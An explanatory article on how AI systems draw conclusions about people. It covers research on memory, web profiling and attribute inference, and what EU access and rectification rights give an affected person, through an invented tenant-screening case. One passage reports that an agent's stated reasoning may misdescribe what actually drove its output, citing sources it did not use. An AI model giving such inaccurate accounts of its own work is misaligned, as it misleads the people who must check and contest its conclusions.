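# Tracing the data behind an AI's conclusions about a person

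## What does it mean to trace a conclusion an AI reached about someone?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draw conclusions about people from conversations, documents, sensors and web searches. Employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies then act on those conclusions. Tracing a conclusion means working back to find what data the system used about the person, how it interpreted that data, and whether the data supports the conclusion.

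Tracing a conclusion can be hard. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is often not possible to find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring or in a claim for public benefits. The affected person, meaning the person a conclusion is about, may never have used the system. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a research tool that uses a language model to draw conclusions from the data on a phone, including some about people close to the phone's user.

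Two European Union laws matter most for people in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. According to the Council of the EU's *The general data protection regulation* page, it governs how organisations may process the personal data of individuals in the EU and sets out those individuals' rights. Under the GDPR, the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the personal data, must answer to the affected person. The AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose. Part of it already applies, and the rest follows in stages until August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The Act distinguishes the provider, which builds an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it.

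### An invented case: Ana and the flat

Ana, an invented person, applies to a letting company for a flat in an EU city, and the company has an agent assess her. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes steps by itself, such as searching, reading files and sending messages. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* points out that the term has no legal definition, but the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests defining it as a system that combines large language models with other tools and is likely to be able to plan, reason, take actions and learn.

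The letting company's agent reads Ana's form and bank statement, searches the web for her name, and looks up what the company already has on file. This gives it four items.

| Label | What the agent read | What it took from it |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Ana's application form | The income she states |
| D2 | Her bank statement | Two irregular deposits |
| D3 | A web page about a redundancy | A woman with Ana's name lost her job |
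| D4 | A stored note of an earlier enquiry | Ana once asked about a six-month lease |

The agent infers "income unstable" from these and scores that conclusion 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or above, so it refuses Ana, although the woman on the web page is somebody else.

The company tells Ana only that it has refused her application. She does not know about the score or the cut-off, or that the agent searched for her name, and she has probably forgotten asking about a six-month lease.

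She at least knows that she applied, but people assessed by an ambient system may lack even that starting point. Such a system collects data continuously in the background through microphones, cameras, screens or other sensors. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study of a monitoring system for older people, conducted with professional caregivers, describes ambient technologies as devices built into everyday surroundings that sense and collect data with little or no direct input from anyone. Some ambient systems are also agents, such as *VisionClaw*, an always-on agent in a pair of smart glasses. *VisionClaw* (2026) contrasts a bystander's worry that the wearer might be recording with the worry that the wearer's AI might be identifying the bystander and running searches. The bystander has not filled in a form or received a refusal, so they have little reason to ask questions.

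### From source data to decision

There are several steps between the bank statement and the refusal, and Ana could object at any of them. Distinguishing these steps helps because an objection that works at one may be useless at the next.

The source data are the items as the system received them, D1 to D4. Ana might most want to see D3, since she did not supply it. She would object that the page is about another woman.

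An observation is a fact the system takes directly from its input before it infers anything, such as "the bank statement shows two irregular deposits." Ana could agree that the statement is genuine but still say the agent misread a date or amount on it.

An inference is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what the data contain. None of the four items includes the words "income unstable" or an equivalent. Ana might accept every observation but reject the inference, perhaps because the deposits were a tax refund and a gift from an aunt, and her salary arrives on the same day each month.

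The decision is the refusal. Even if Ana's income is a little uneven, she could argue that the company set its cut-off too low or should have considered her savings. A decision like this is automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that makes the middle of this chain visible. In their example a woman asks a chatbot to help her edit a sick-leave note to her manager. From her messages the tool extracts observations: she woke up with a fever again, and she says she can send a client handoff tonight. From those it infers, with a stated confidence of 78%, that she may feel pressure to work while ill, and also that she may have a continuing health problem. She wrote neither of these things. The tool links each inference to the observations under it, and each observation to the message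 it came from, so that the woman can check where a conclusion started. (Chatbot makers tend to call stored observations "memory", which is why researchers distinguish memory from inference.)

Observation and inference are harder to separate than the example suggests. D3 records that a woman called Ana lost her job, which is an observation. The claim that she is the Ana who wants the flat is an inference, and a false one, but a file that recorded it as "applicant made redundant" would make it look like a fact. Anyone who checked only the last step, from "redundant" to "income unstable", would miss the error.

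*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) describes how European regulators divide personal data into data that a person provided, data that somebody observed, and data that somebody inferred or derived. They use "observed" to describe how data was collected, so an app that records its user's location gathers observed data. An observation in Ana's case, however, can come from any input, including a form she filled in herself.

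The law gives inferences about a person the same status as other personal data. CNPD's *CHAPTER I*, the Luxembourg data protection authority's copy of the GDPR's opening articles, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this wording that an inference about an identifiable person is personal data even if that person supplied none of the information behind it. "Income unstable" is therefore data about Ana, as much as her bank statement is. The same article calls this sort of processing profiling, and its examples include predictions of a person's "economic situation" and "reliability". The EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR, but member states want to keep the definition of personal data as it is, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating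 stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Correcting one step does not automatically correct the ones after it. If the company deletes D3 from Ana's file, the score stays at 0.70 until somebody reruns the assessment, and it may not be clear what to rerun. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule they applied, who applied it, to what material and with what limits. Later readers then take the label for more than it meant. A colleague who finds "income unstable" in Ana's file next year may think the company established this, when it was a guess with a numerical score.

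### Three questions that people confuse

If the company agrees to talk to Ana, she will want to know what data the system had about her, which of those data changed its conclusion, and whether the conclusion is justified. These questions call for different evidence, and a company can answer one fully and honestly without answering the others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording and checking what agents do, makes nearly the same distinctions between what happened during an agent's run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it.

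**What data did the system have?** Records can show this, if someone kept them. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, describes it as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which helps others judge its quality and reliability. Data engineers use the term lineage for the datasets and processing steps that produced a given output. For an agent, the basic record is the trace, a log of the steps it took in one task, with their inputs and outputs. Ana's trace would show the search for her name, the page the agent opened, the note it retrieved and the score it returned.

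That would give her much more than she has now. She would learn that D3 was among the pages the agent opened, but not whether it affected the conclusion, since an agent can open a page and get nothing from it.

**Which data changed the conclusion?** Here somebody has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Attribution is an estimate of how much each input changed an AI's output. The most direct method is to leave an item out and run the system again: if Ana's score falls below 0.50 without D3, the company refused her because of another woman's redundancy, and if it stays at 0.70, removing that page alone would not have helped her. (In research on text generation "attribution" often means something else, the linking of a claim to a source that supports it.)

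Neither a trace nor the agent's own account of its reasons can replace this test. Wang and colleagues say that a log can directly show whether an item was used, but people must infer whether the result depended on it, for example by replaying the run with a change. They treat an agent's stated reasoning as more text the model produced, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. If the company asked its agent why it scored Ana at 0.70 and the agent named the deposits, that would be weak evidence that the score depended on them.

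The explanation people usually get, if they get any, is a counterfactual one, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give a typical example, in which a lender would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Such explanations are easy to understand, and a company can generate them without examining the model's internal workings. But many of them are usually true at once. Ana might have passed with a different bank statement, without the web page, or with a higher salary, and a company that gives her only one of these explanations chooses which one she sees.

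**Is the conclusion justified?** In the survey's terms, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. D3 is a false item that may have changed the score more than anything else in the file, but it is not evidence about Ana's income. The agent may also have given almost no weight to the salary on D1, which may be the best evidence the company has.

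*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes decisions that misjudge the facts about a person from decisions that misjudge what the available data warrant. If Ana's income is steady, "income unstable" is false, however sensible it looked given her file. If two odd deposits are too little evidence, the conclusion was unwarranted, and it would remain so even if Ana lost her job the following week. Ana can show that the conclusion is false using facts about her own life, but to show that it was unwarranted she needs to know what the agent relied on, and the company has that information.

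Brandes notes that when an EU institution fails to state adequate reasons for a decision, the Court of Justice treats this as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. Similarly, a complete record of Ana's assessment could be accurate in every line even if the decision it documents was bad.

### Explaining and contesting

An explanation describes how a system arrived at a result, while a justification gives reasons why the result is acceptable. People confuse the two partly because someone who asks "why did you refuse me?" could want either. Telling Ana "Your score was 0.70 and our limit is 0.50" correctly explains why she was refused, but it gives her no reason to accept the decision.

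Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can challenge a conclusion and have it reconsidered. Most writers see explanation as a means to contestability. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analyses submissions on the subject, calls explainability an enabler but leaves open whether an explanation that helps someone decide to complain is also enough for the review that follows. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) lists forms a challenge can take, including control over the input data, requests to revise a decision, and audits.

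Researchers disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that somebody revoke a decision, or at least review it. They contrast this with the broader account of Alfrink and colleagues, who in 2023 described contestability as protection against fallible, unaccountable or unjust decisions through the possibility of human intervention. Huang and Grote prefer the narrow definition for a practical reason. Whether a letting company should use an AI agent to score tenants at all is a question about the whole system and everyone it assesses, and the evidence for answering it, such as error rates, differs from what Ana needs for her own case.

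That seems right about the evidence, but as a definition it leaves out the reconsideration Ana also needs. She could have the full trace and a careful attribution for every item, and still not get the conclusion reconsidered if the company has nobody to read her complaint. Huang and Grote allow for this by calling information only a "basis", which works if other conditions, such as legal safeguards, are in place. An affected person needs those conditions too, so contestability here includes reconsideration as well as information.

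Contesting a decision also differs from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, such as "Show six months of regular deposits and apply again." Recourse assumes that the refusal was sound and that the applicant should change. If the refusal depended on D3, such advice may be useless to Ana, because nothing she does with her bank account will change what happened to a stranger with her name.

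## What do AI systems conclude about people, and from what data?

Many AI systems keep notes like D4, the record of Ana's earlier enquiry. They often write these notes without being asked, using whatever passes through a chat, an inbox, a screen or a microphone. Researchers have measured the accuracy of conclusions drawn from several kinds of source. Most of the figures are high, but they depend considerably on who decided what the right answer was.

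### From a screenshot to a stored statement

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes, step by step, a system called the General User Model. It monitors what someone does on a computer and keeps a list of plain-English statements about that person, each with a confidence value between 0 and 1. Other programs, such as an assistant, can consult the list.

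Small programs first capture the raw material. One takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images turns the screenshot into text. Others pass on notifications and saved files. (Shaikh and colleagues call this raw material "observations", a different use of the word from the one here.)

An audit step then checks whether the system should keep the material. A language model identifies the type of data, whom it concerns and who would receive it, and compares this with what the user normally shares. For instance, if a professor types a banking password, the audit should block it.

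The language model writes out its reasoning about what remains, then derives statements from it. A wedding invitation on the screen yields "User is invited to friend's wedding", with a confidence of 1.0, and a statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. The first is an observation and the second an inference, but the system stores both as the same kind of entry, and only the confidence score indicates the difference. The score is a guess, since the system gets it by prompting the language model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

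The system stores each statement with its supporting material, the reasoning, and an estimate of how quickly the statement will go out of date. When a new statement arrives, the system searches for related older ones, favouring recent ones, and may rewrite them. In one example, it had recorded that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It merged these into a broader statement, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10 out of 10.

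In a later task, an assistant retrieves the statements that seem relevant and acts on them. After seeing the wedding invitation, the assistant built by Shaikh and colleagues found one of the researchers a place to rent a suit within budget. Retrieval matters to anyone tracing a conclusion, because a system can store a statement for years without using it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates memory, which keeps information between tasks, from the user model, which is the part a system uses in a particular decision.

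In an accuracy test, 18 people fed the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as true, including every statement with the highest confidence. Five more people, who all knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, ran the system on their screens for five days and rated 79% as true.

The confidence values were less impressive. Shaikh and colleagues checked them with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the confidence *p* and the truth *y*, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

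Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0, and a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. The system scored 0.17 on the email test and 0.28 on the screen test, mainly because its confidence in true statements was too low. A confidence value that someone finds in their own file is therefore weak evidence of whether the statement is true.

Some errors came from text by or about other people, like D3 in Ana's file. One participant found that the system had used a phishing email to infer their interests with fairly high confidence.

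The system also produced information about people who had never installed it. It named one participant's friends, and inferred who another's roommate was and what the two could afford when they moved. Only the participants, not the friends or the roommate, could read, correct and delete the statements in their own list. Participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as breaches of their own privacy, but nobody asked the friends which statements they considered breaches of theirs.

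### What ChatGPT remembered

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the same process in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. Eighty users requested their chat histories under the GDPR and donated them for research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and nearly three quarters were men.

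ChatGPT's logs record when it updates its memory, so the researchers could trace each entry to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers got this figure by searching the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", which appeared in only 84 cases. The search would miss requests worded differently, but it would have to miss a great many to lower the percentage substantially.

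The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health or religion. About a third of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive details. To check the model's labels, two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries themselves. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time, so the 28% figure is approximate. It is probably also too low legally, because the GDPR defines personal data so broadly that it would cover almost everything in a named user's memory.

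The psychological labels were more consistent. In their sample, the researchers agreed with each other on 96% of these labels and with GPT-4o on 93%. GPT-4o labeled 52% of entries as containing an emotion, desire, intention, belief or other mental state. Desires were by far the most common, appearing in 73% of those entries. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure over major career decisions.

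Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure measures how many of an entry's words appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier memory entries. The overlap was 47% with only the message that triggered the entry, and 63% with the user's messages in the same conversation. Some of the apparent grounding may therefore come from memories repeating earlier ones.

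A separate test comes closer to the question an affected person would ask. GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the user's history:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings. They agreed with each other almost every time and with the model 93.7% of the time. Some entries got low ratings only because they came from uploaded files that the model could not access. Others did go beyond what the user had said. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored the claim that the user likes Nirvana. That mistake is harmless, but inferring a trait from a question in the same way could turn Ana's enquiry about a six-month lease into "does not intend to stay".

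### Conclusions from ordinary writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad measurement of what language models can infer about a person from their writing. It tested nine models on 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, asking them to infer eight attributes, such as age, location, occupation and income. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

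GPT-4, the best model at the time, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), though the income figure is based on only 40 labels. After a commercial tool deleted place names and other identifying details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

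"Right" here means that the model agreed with the researchers, who read the profiles and labelled them by hand. Their labels were probably good, because they could see which forum a comment came from and could search the web for the harder cases. But nobody checked the labels with the people who wrote the comments. If a profile misled the researchers and the model in the same way, the model's answer still counted as right.

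The comments date from 2012 to early 2016, years before these models existed, so the commenters could hardly have guarded against this. People do not seem much better at it now. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 people in the United States and asked which attributes a model could infer. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote a text to hide a particular attribute, they succeeded 28% of the time.

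### Profiles from the public web

An agent can find a person's writing itself, without being given a collection of it first. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a name and an affiliation, such as a university. It searches the web, scores the results for relevance and novelty, reads the promising pages, and adds, updates or deletes facts in a profile. It uses what it has learned to choose its next searches. It also combines facts from different sites into conclusions that no single page contains.

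The agent was first tested on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 details per person in about 21 minutes, at a cost of less than $3. Of these details, 93% were correct, which leaves about seven errors per profile on average. Human experts took 18 minutes and found about 15 details, all of them correct.

Academics are easy to profile because universities and publishers put so much about them online. In a second test, the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build profiles of 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who each checked their own. They confirmed 92% of the facts but only 70% of the web addresses. In the first test, every address the agent gave with Gemini had counted as correct, meaning that the page was accessible and matched the person. Sources may therefore be less reliable for people without an academic's orderly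 online record. Ana's case could be even harder, because the letting company's agent searched for her name alone and had no affiliation to rule out other people with the same name.

For one volunteer, the agent combined posts from cafés near the person's workplace in one city, weekend posts from another city, and regular visits to expensive restaurants. From these it worked out the person's weekly commute, where the family home was, and roughly how wealthy the person was. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed all of it.

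None of this requires the person to use AI, or even to post anything. A university, an employer or a sports club may have published the information, and three quarters of the volunteers found details online that someone had published without their consent. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, classify privacy incidents involving language models by who is exposed. They say that inferring attributes and gathering scattered facts both expose bystanders. They also reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences and found that less than 8% dealt with these two problems or with leaks through agents.

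### What an assistant's replies give away

An assistant that knows something about its user can reveal it without stating it. Suppose someone with diabetes asks an assistant to book a hotel for a work trip. If the assistant requests a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, the colleague who arranges the travel can guess that the person has diabetes.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They invented ten users, gave each an ordinary set of memories, and added records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, a religion or a low income. Five models then answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. A separate model read only the reply and guessed the user's private attributes. The researchers excluded cases where the task required the sensitive information, and subtracted the rate at which the separate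 model named the attribute when the memory held no such records.

The table shows the results for assistants instructed not to overshare. A case counts if any of five replies revealed the attribute.

| Model | Reply names the attribute | First guess identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
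| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

These rates are close to a worst case, because they count the worst of five replies and the guesser was told to look for private attributes. A hotel clerk usually doesn't look for them, but a company's agent might well do so. If Ana's assistant wrote to the letting company that a cheaper flat "works best for my budget", the company's agent could draw a conclusion about her income from words she had never seen. Her assistant's memory might also hold facts about her partner, and a request on the partner's behalf could reveal those in the same way.

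An outsider can learn more by asking repeatedly. Li, Xiao and colleagues wrote a program that sends an assistant a series of ordinary requests and infers facts about the user from the assistant's choices, without reading the stored memory. If the assistant picks vegetarian restaurants and later vegetarian catering, though neither request mentioned diet, the program infers that the user is probably vegetarian.

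### Cameras and microphones

Ambient systems collect material that people do not compose. *Black Mirror?* (2026) distinguishes smart glasses that respond to commands from wearable cameras that record all the time and summarise the wearer's day. Earlier studies it reviews found that such cameras routinely capture intimate moments, and that even dull footage can reveal relationships, routines and locations.

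First-person video also reveals information about the person wearing the camera. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what models could infer about wearers from thousands of first-person clips. The models recovered attributes such as identity, scene, gender and race with 70–80% accuracy. The wearer's hands can reveal gender, race and age, and a model can match the footage to video of the same person from another camera. The 70–80% range covers tasks of very different difficulty. The gender test had only two options, so random guessing would be right about half the time, whereas identifying a wearer meant finding other clips of the same person in a large collection.

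Sound can also support conclusions about people who are out of view. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve attributes someone might try to infer from a recording, including health, income, occupation and personality. In the system it describes, a language model sends questions to a second model that can process audio, then checks and combines the answers. This system beat the audio model alone by 9.8% to 40.7%. Part of the test used characters from television dramas, whose details the researchers took from the plot. An actor playing a rich man tries to sound the way audiences expect a rich man to sound, so success on these clips may partly reflect shared stereotypes. A system that had learned those stereotypes would misjudge real people who do not fit them.

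An AI system could draw any of these inferences about a visitor to a home with an always-on microphone. A ChatGPT user can at least open a list of memories, but the visitor has no account to check and may not know that the device exists.

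## Can people in the EU see inferences about them and where these came from?

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone in the EU can send a company or other data controller an access request, a legal demand to see the data it holds about them, even if they have never used its products. The controller normally has a month to answer and cannot charge for a first copy. Ana can therefore write to the letting company. A visitor recorded by an always-on microphone can also make a request, though probably to the company behind the device rather than the householder, because the GDPR does not cover purely household activities.

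Ana can expect to see the conclusion "income unstable". She has a weaker claim to the path that led to it, because most of Article 15 concerns data, not reasoning. (One item, Article 15(1)(h), separately requires information about the logic behind some automated decisions.)

### The conclusion itself

Article 15 requires the controller to confirm whether it is processing data about the person and, if so, to give access to that data. The GDPR's wide definition of personal data suggests that an inference such as "income unstable" counts, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not always treated assessments as personal data.

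In *YS and Others* (C-141/12), decided in 2014 under the law that preceded the GDPR, applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal note in which a case officer recorded their details and analysed how the law applied to them. The Court held that the details were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that an applicant can check a date of birth and have it corrected, but cannot check a legal analysis in the same way. It also said that giving access to the analysis would create a right to see administrative documents, which was not the purpose of data protection law.

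On a broad reading of that ruling, the letting company could give Ana her own bank statement but withhold the conclusion "income unstable". But in 2017 the Court took a wider view of personal data in *Nowak* (C-434/16). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, asked for his marked script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. It said "any information" includes opinions and assessments, provided that their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

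The Court distinguished *YS* without overruling it, so reasoning about what the law requires is still not personal data. Assessments of a person are personal data, which covers "income unstable" as well as the examiner's comments. A 2023 ruling about the Austrian credit agency CRIF (C-487/21) leaves little doubt about this, because the Court counted an assessment of someone's creditworthiness or ability to pay as personal data. *YS* could still matter when a public body uses an agent to apply legal rules, for instance to decide whether two flatmates count as a couple under benefits law, because officials could argue that this part of the agent's output was legal analysis and so not personal data.

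Article 15 is also limited in practice to data that the controller has. It would be hard to read it as requiring the controller to find out what a model would infer if prompted. If the agent had passed on only the word "refuse" and the company had deleted everything else, Ana would have no score to see.

### Its source and its recipients

When a controller did not collect data from the person, Article 15(1)(g) entitles the person to "any available information as to their source". For D3, the page about the redundancy, that should mean at least the web address, if the company kept it.

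This provision works less well for the inference. The company's own agent produced "income unstable", so the company did not collect it from anyone. If Ana asked for the source, the company could truthfully reply "our own assessment", which would not help her. She would do better to ask where the company got the redundancy story, but she could only ask that if she knew the story was in her file.

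The company might also object that D3 is not Ana's data, because it concerns another woman. Ana has a good answer under the *Nowak* test. The company used the page to assess her, and she may have lost the flat because of it, so both the page's purpose and its effect link it to her. The page is also the other woman's personal data, and under Article 15(4) a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others. But the page is public, so this seems a poor reason to withhold its address from Ana.

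Article 15(1)(c) covers "recipients or categories of recipient". In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), a man asked the Austrian postal company who had received his data, and it replied with categories such as advertisers and IT companies. The Court ruled in 2023 that the controller must name the actual recipients if the person wants their names. The controller may give only categories if it cannot identify the recipients or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

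The GDPR's definition of a recipient includes service providers acting for the controller. If the letting company's agent runs on another firm's model, Ana should get that firm's name, and the name of any tenant-screening database that received her score. These names don't reveal where the conclusion came from, but she can send each recipient an access request. If the letting company corrects her data, Article 19 generally requires it to tell the recipients.

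### What counts as a copy

The right to a copy, in Article 15(3), comes closest to showing Ana where the conclusion came from. In the CRIF case, a man asked the agency for copies of emails and database extracts containing his data, and it sent him a summary. The Court held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. This does not create a right to documents as such, but the controller must provide extracts, or even whole documents, if the person needs them to exercise their GDPR rights.

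The Court added that context is essential when a controller has generated data from other data. An inference is data of this kind. "Income unstable, 0.70" means little without the deposits, the web page and the note about the lease, and Ana could argue that the label and number alone are not an intelligible copy. How much context a company must add is less clear. A list of the four items might be enough, or Ana might also need to see what the agent took from each.

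*Pankki S* (C-579/21), also from 2023, concerned records of who had looked at a file. An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, learned that colleagues had consulted his customer data and asked who had done so, when and why. The bank said it had wanted to check whether he was the same person as a debtor with his surname, but it would not name the colleagues. The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. Even then, the employees' own rights had to be taken into account.

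### Would Ana get the agent's trace?

None of these cases involved an agent, but together they cover most of what a trace contains.

| Part of the trace | Closest ruling | Would Ana get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search for her name, with its time and purpose | *Pankki S* | Yes |
| The web page about the redundancy | *Nowak*, on purpose and effect | Probably |
| The stored note about a six-month lease | None needed: it is plainly about her | Yes |
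| The agent's written reasoning about her income | *Nowak*, on assessments | Probably, except for any legal analysis |
| The score of 0.70 | The CRIF case | Yes |
| The cut-off of 0.50 and the agent's general instructions | *Nowak*, on exam questions | Probably not as her personal data |

The last row follows from a smaller point in *Nowak*, where the Court held that the exam questions were not the candidate's personal data. Like an exam question, a company's cut-off is the same for everyone, so Ana would have to ask for it under Article 15(1)(h).

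The written reasoning would be personal data even if it misdescribes how the agent reached its score, because it still makes statements about Ana.

The company could still object to handing over the log itself. Ana has a right to the data in it, but after the CRIF ruling she would have to show that she needs the file itself to exercise her rights. She has a good argument, because the order of the steps shows where "a woman called Ana lost her job" became "applicant made redundant", and without that she cannot say what the company should correct. The company might remove other people's details and claim that some instructions are trade secrets. Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, trade secrets can justify caution but not a refusal to give any information. The *Pankki S* protection for employees would not help the company much, since software has no privacy to protect.

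### Correcting a prediction or an opinion

Article 16 of the GDPR entitles people to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding their own statement. Under Article 18, people who dispute the accuracy of their data can also ask the controller to restrict its use while checking it.

This works well for observations. If the agent misread a deposit of €900 as €90, Ana can show the bank statement. It works badly for conclusions, because there may be no fact to compare them with. "Likely to miss a rent payment within a year" is not yet true or false. Even if Ana never missed a payment, a company could defend a probability of 70% because it allowed for that outcome. "Unlikely to be a good tenant" is an opinion, and the company can say that it does hold that opinion.

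The Court set similar limits in *Nowak*. A candidate cannot use rectification to correct wrong answers after the exam. But the data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up the scripts and attributed another person's answers to the candidate, or if the comments did not properly record the examiner's view. These are errors in the record, and the Court did not suggest that a candidate could use rectification to dispute the examiner's judgement.

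Ana has one complaint of each kind. D3 is like a mixed-up exam script because the company put another woman's redundancy in Ana's file, and Ana should be able to have it removed. Her objection that two odd deposits do not make an income unstable is more like a complaint about harsh marking. She can add a statement that the deposits were a tax refund and a gift, but Article 16 does not clearly oblige the company to change its conclusion, or even to run the assessment again. Rectification therefore helps Ana correct a false conclusion if she can prove the facts, but it offers little help against a conclusion that the data do not justify.

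Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy principle already applies to opinions too. That seems right at least for an opinion that rests on a false fact, such as a score that depended on D3, though Ana would first have to show that the score depended on it.

Ana could also ask the company to erase the inference, but even if it did, the agent could draw it again from the same bank statement the next time she applied.

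### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that EU law protects inferences less well than the data people supply themselves, although inferences may do them more harm. They take *YS* and *Nowak* to mean that data protection law is not meant to ensure that decisions about people are accurate or fully transparent. They propose a new right to fill the gap.

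The right would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, and that are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. Before using such an inference, a controller would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge the inference as unreasonable.

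The proposal would put the burden of justification on the party that holds the evidence. In Ana's case, the company would have to justify searching the web for applicants' names, show that irregular deposits are relevant to whether tenants pay their rent, and say how often its agent is right.

A new right would overlap with the GDPR, which already requires fairness, accuracy and data minimisation, and an impact assessment for high-risk processing. But it could still add to these duties, because a company can carry out an impact assessment without ever showing Ana why it thought two deposits were enough.

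A more serious difficulty is that statistical reliability is measured across many applicants, and a method that is right nine times out of ten is still wrong about one person in ten. A company could fully meet the justification duty and still refuse Ana because of a stranger's redundancy. She would need the second half of the proposal, the challenge, much more than the first.

The duty also suits some systems better than others. A lender whose credit score uses a fixed list of inputs can justify each one in advance. An agent that chooses its own searches may use a source nobody at the company had considered, so the company could justify only its general method and the limits it sets. Businesses would also object to the cost and to disclosing how their models work. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would need to be balanced against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom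 to conduct a business. The EU has not adopted their proposal.

### When is an access request abusive?

Article 12(5) allows a controller to charge for a request, or refuse it, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a press release, summarises a decision of 19 March 2026 on when a person's first request can be excessive. A man in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and sent it an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing published reports that he regularly subscribed to companies' newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation. He claimed at least €1,000 for the refusal.

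The Court held that a first request can be excessive, but only if the controller shows that the person made it to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim, rather than to learn about the processing and check its lawfulness. A court may consider whether the person chose to supply the data, why they did so, how soon the request followed, and whether they have made many similar requests and claims. The German court that referred the case must apply this test to the facts.

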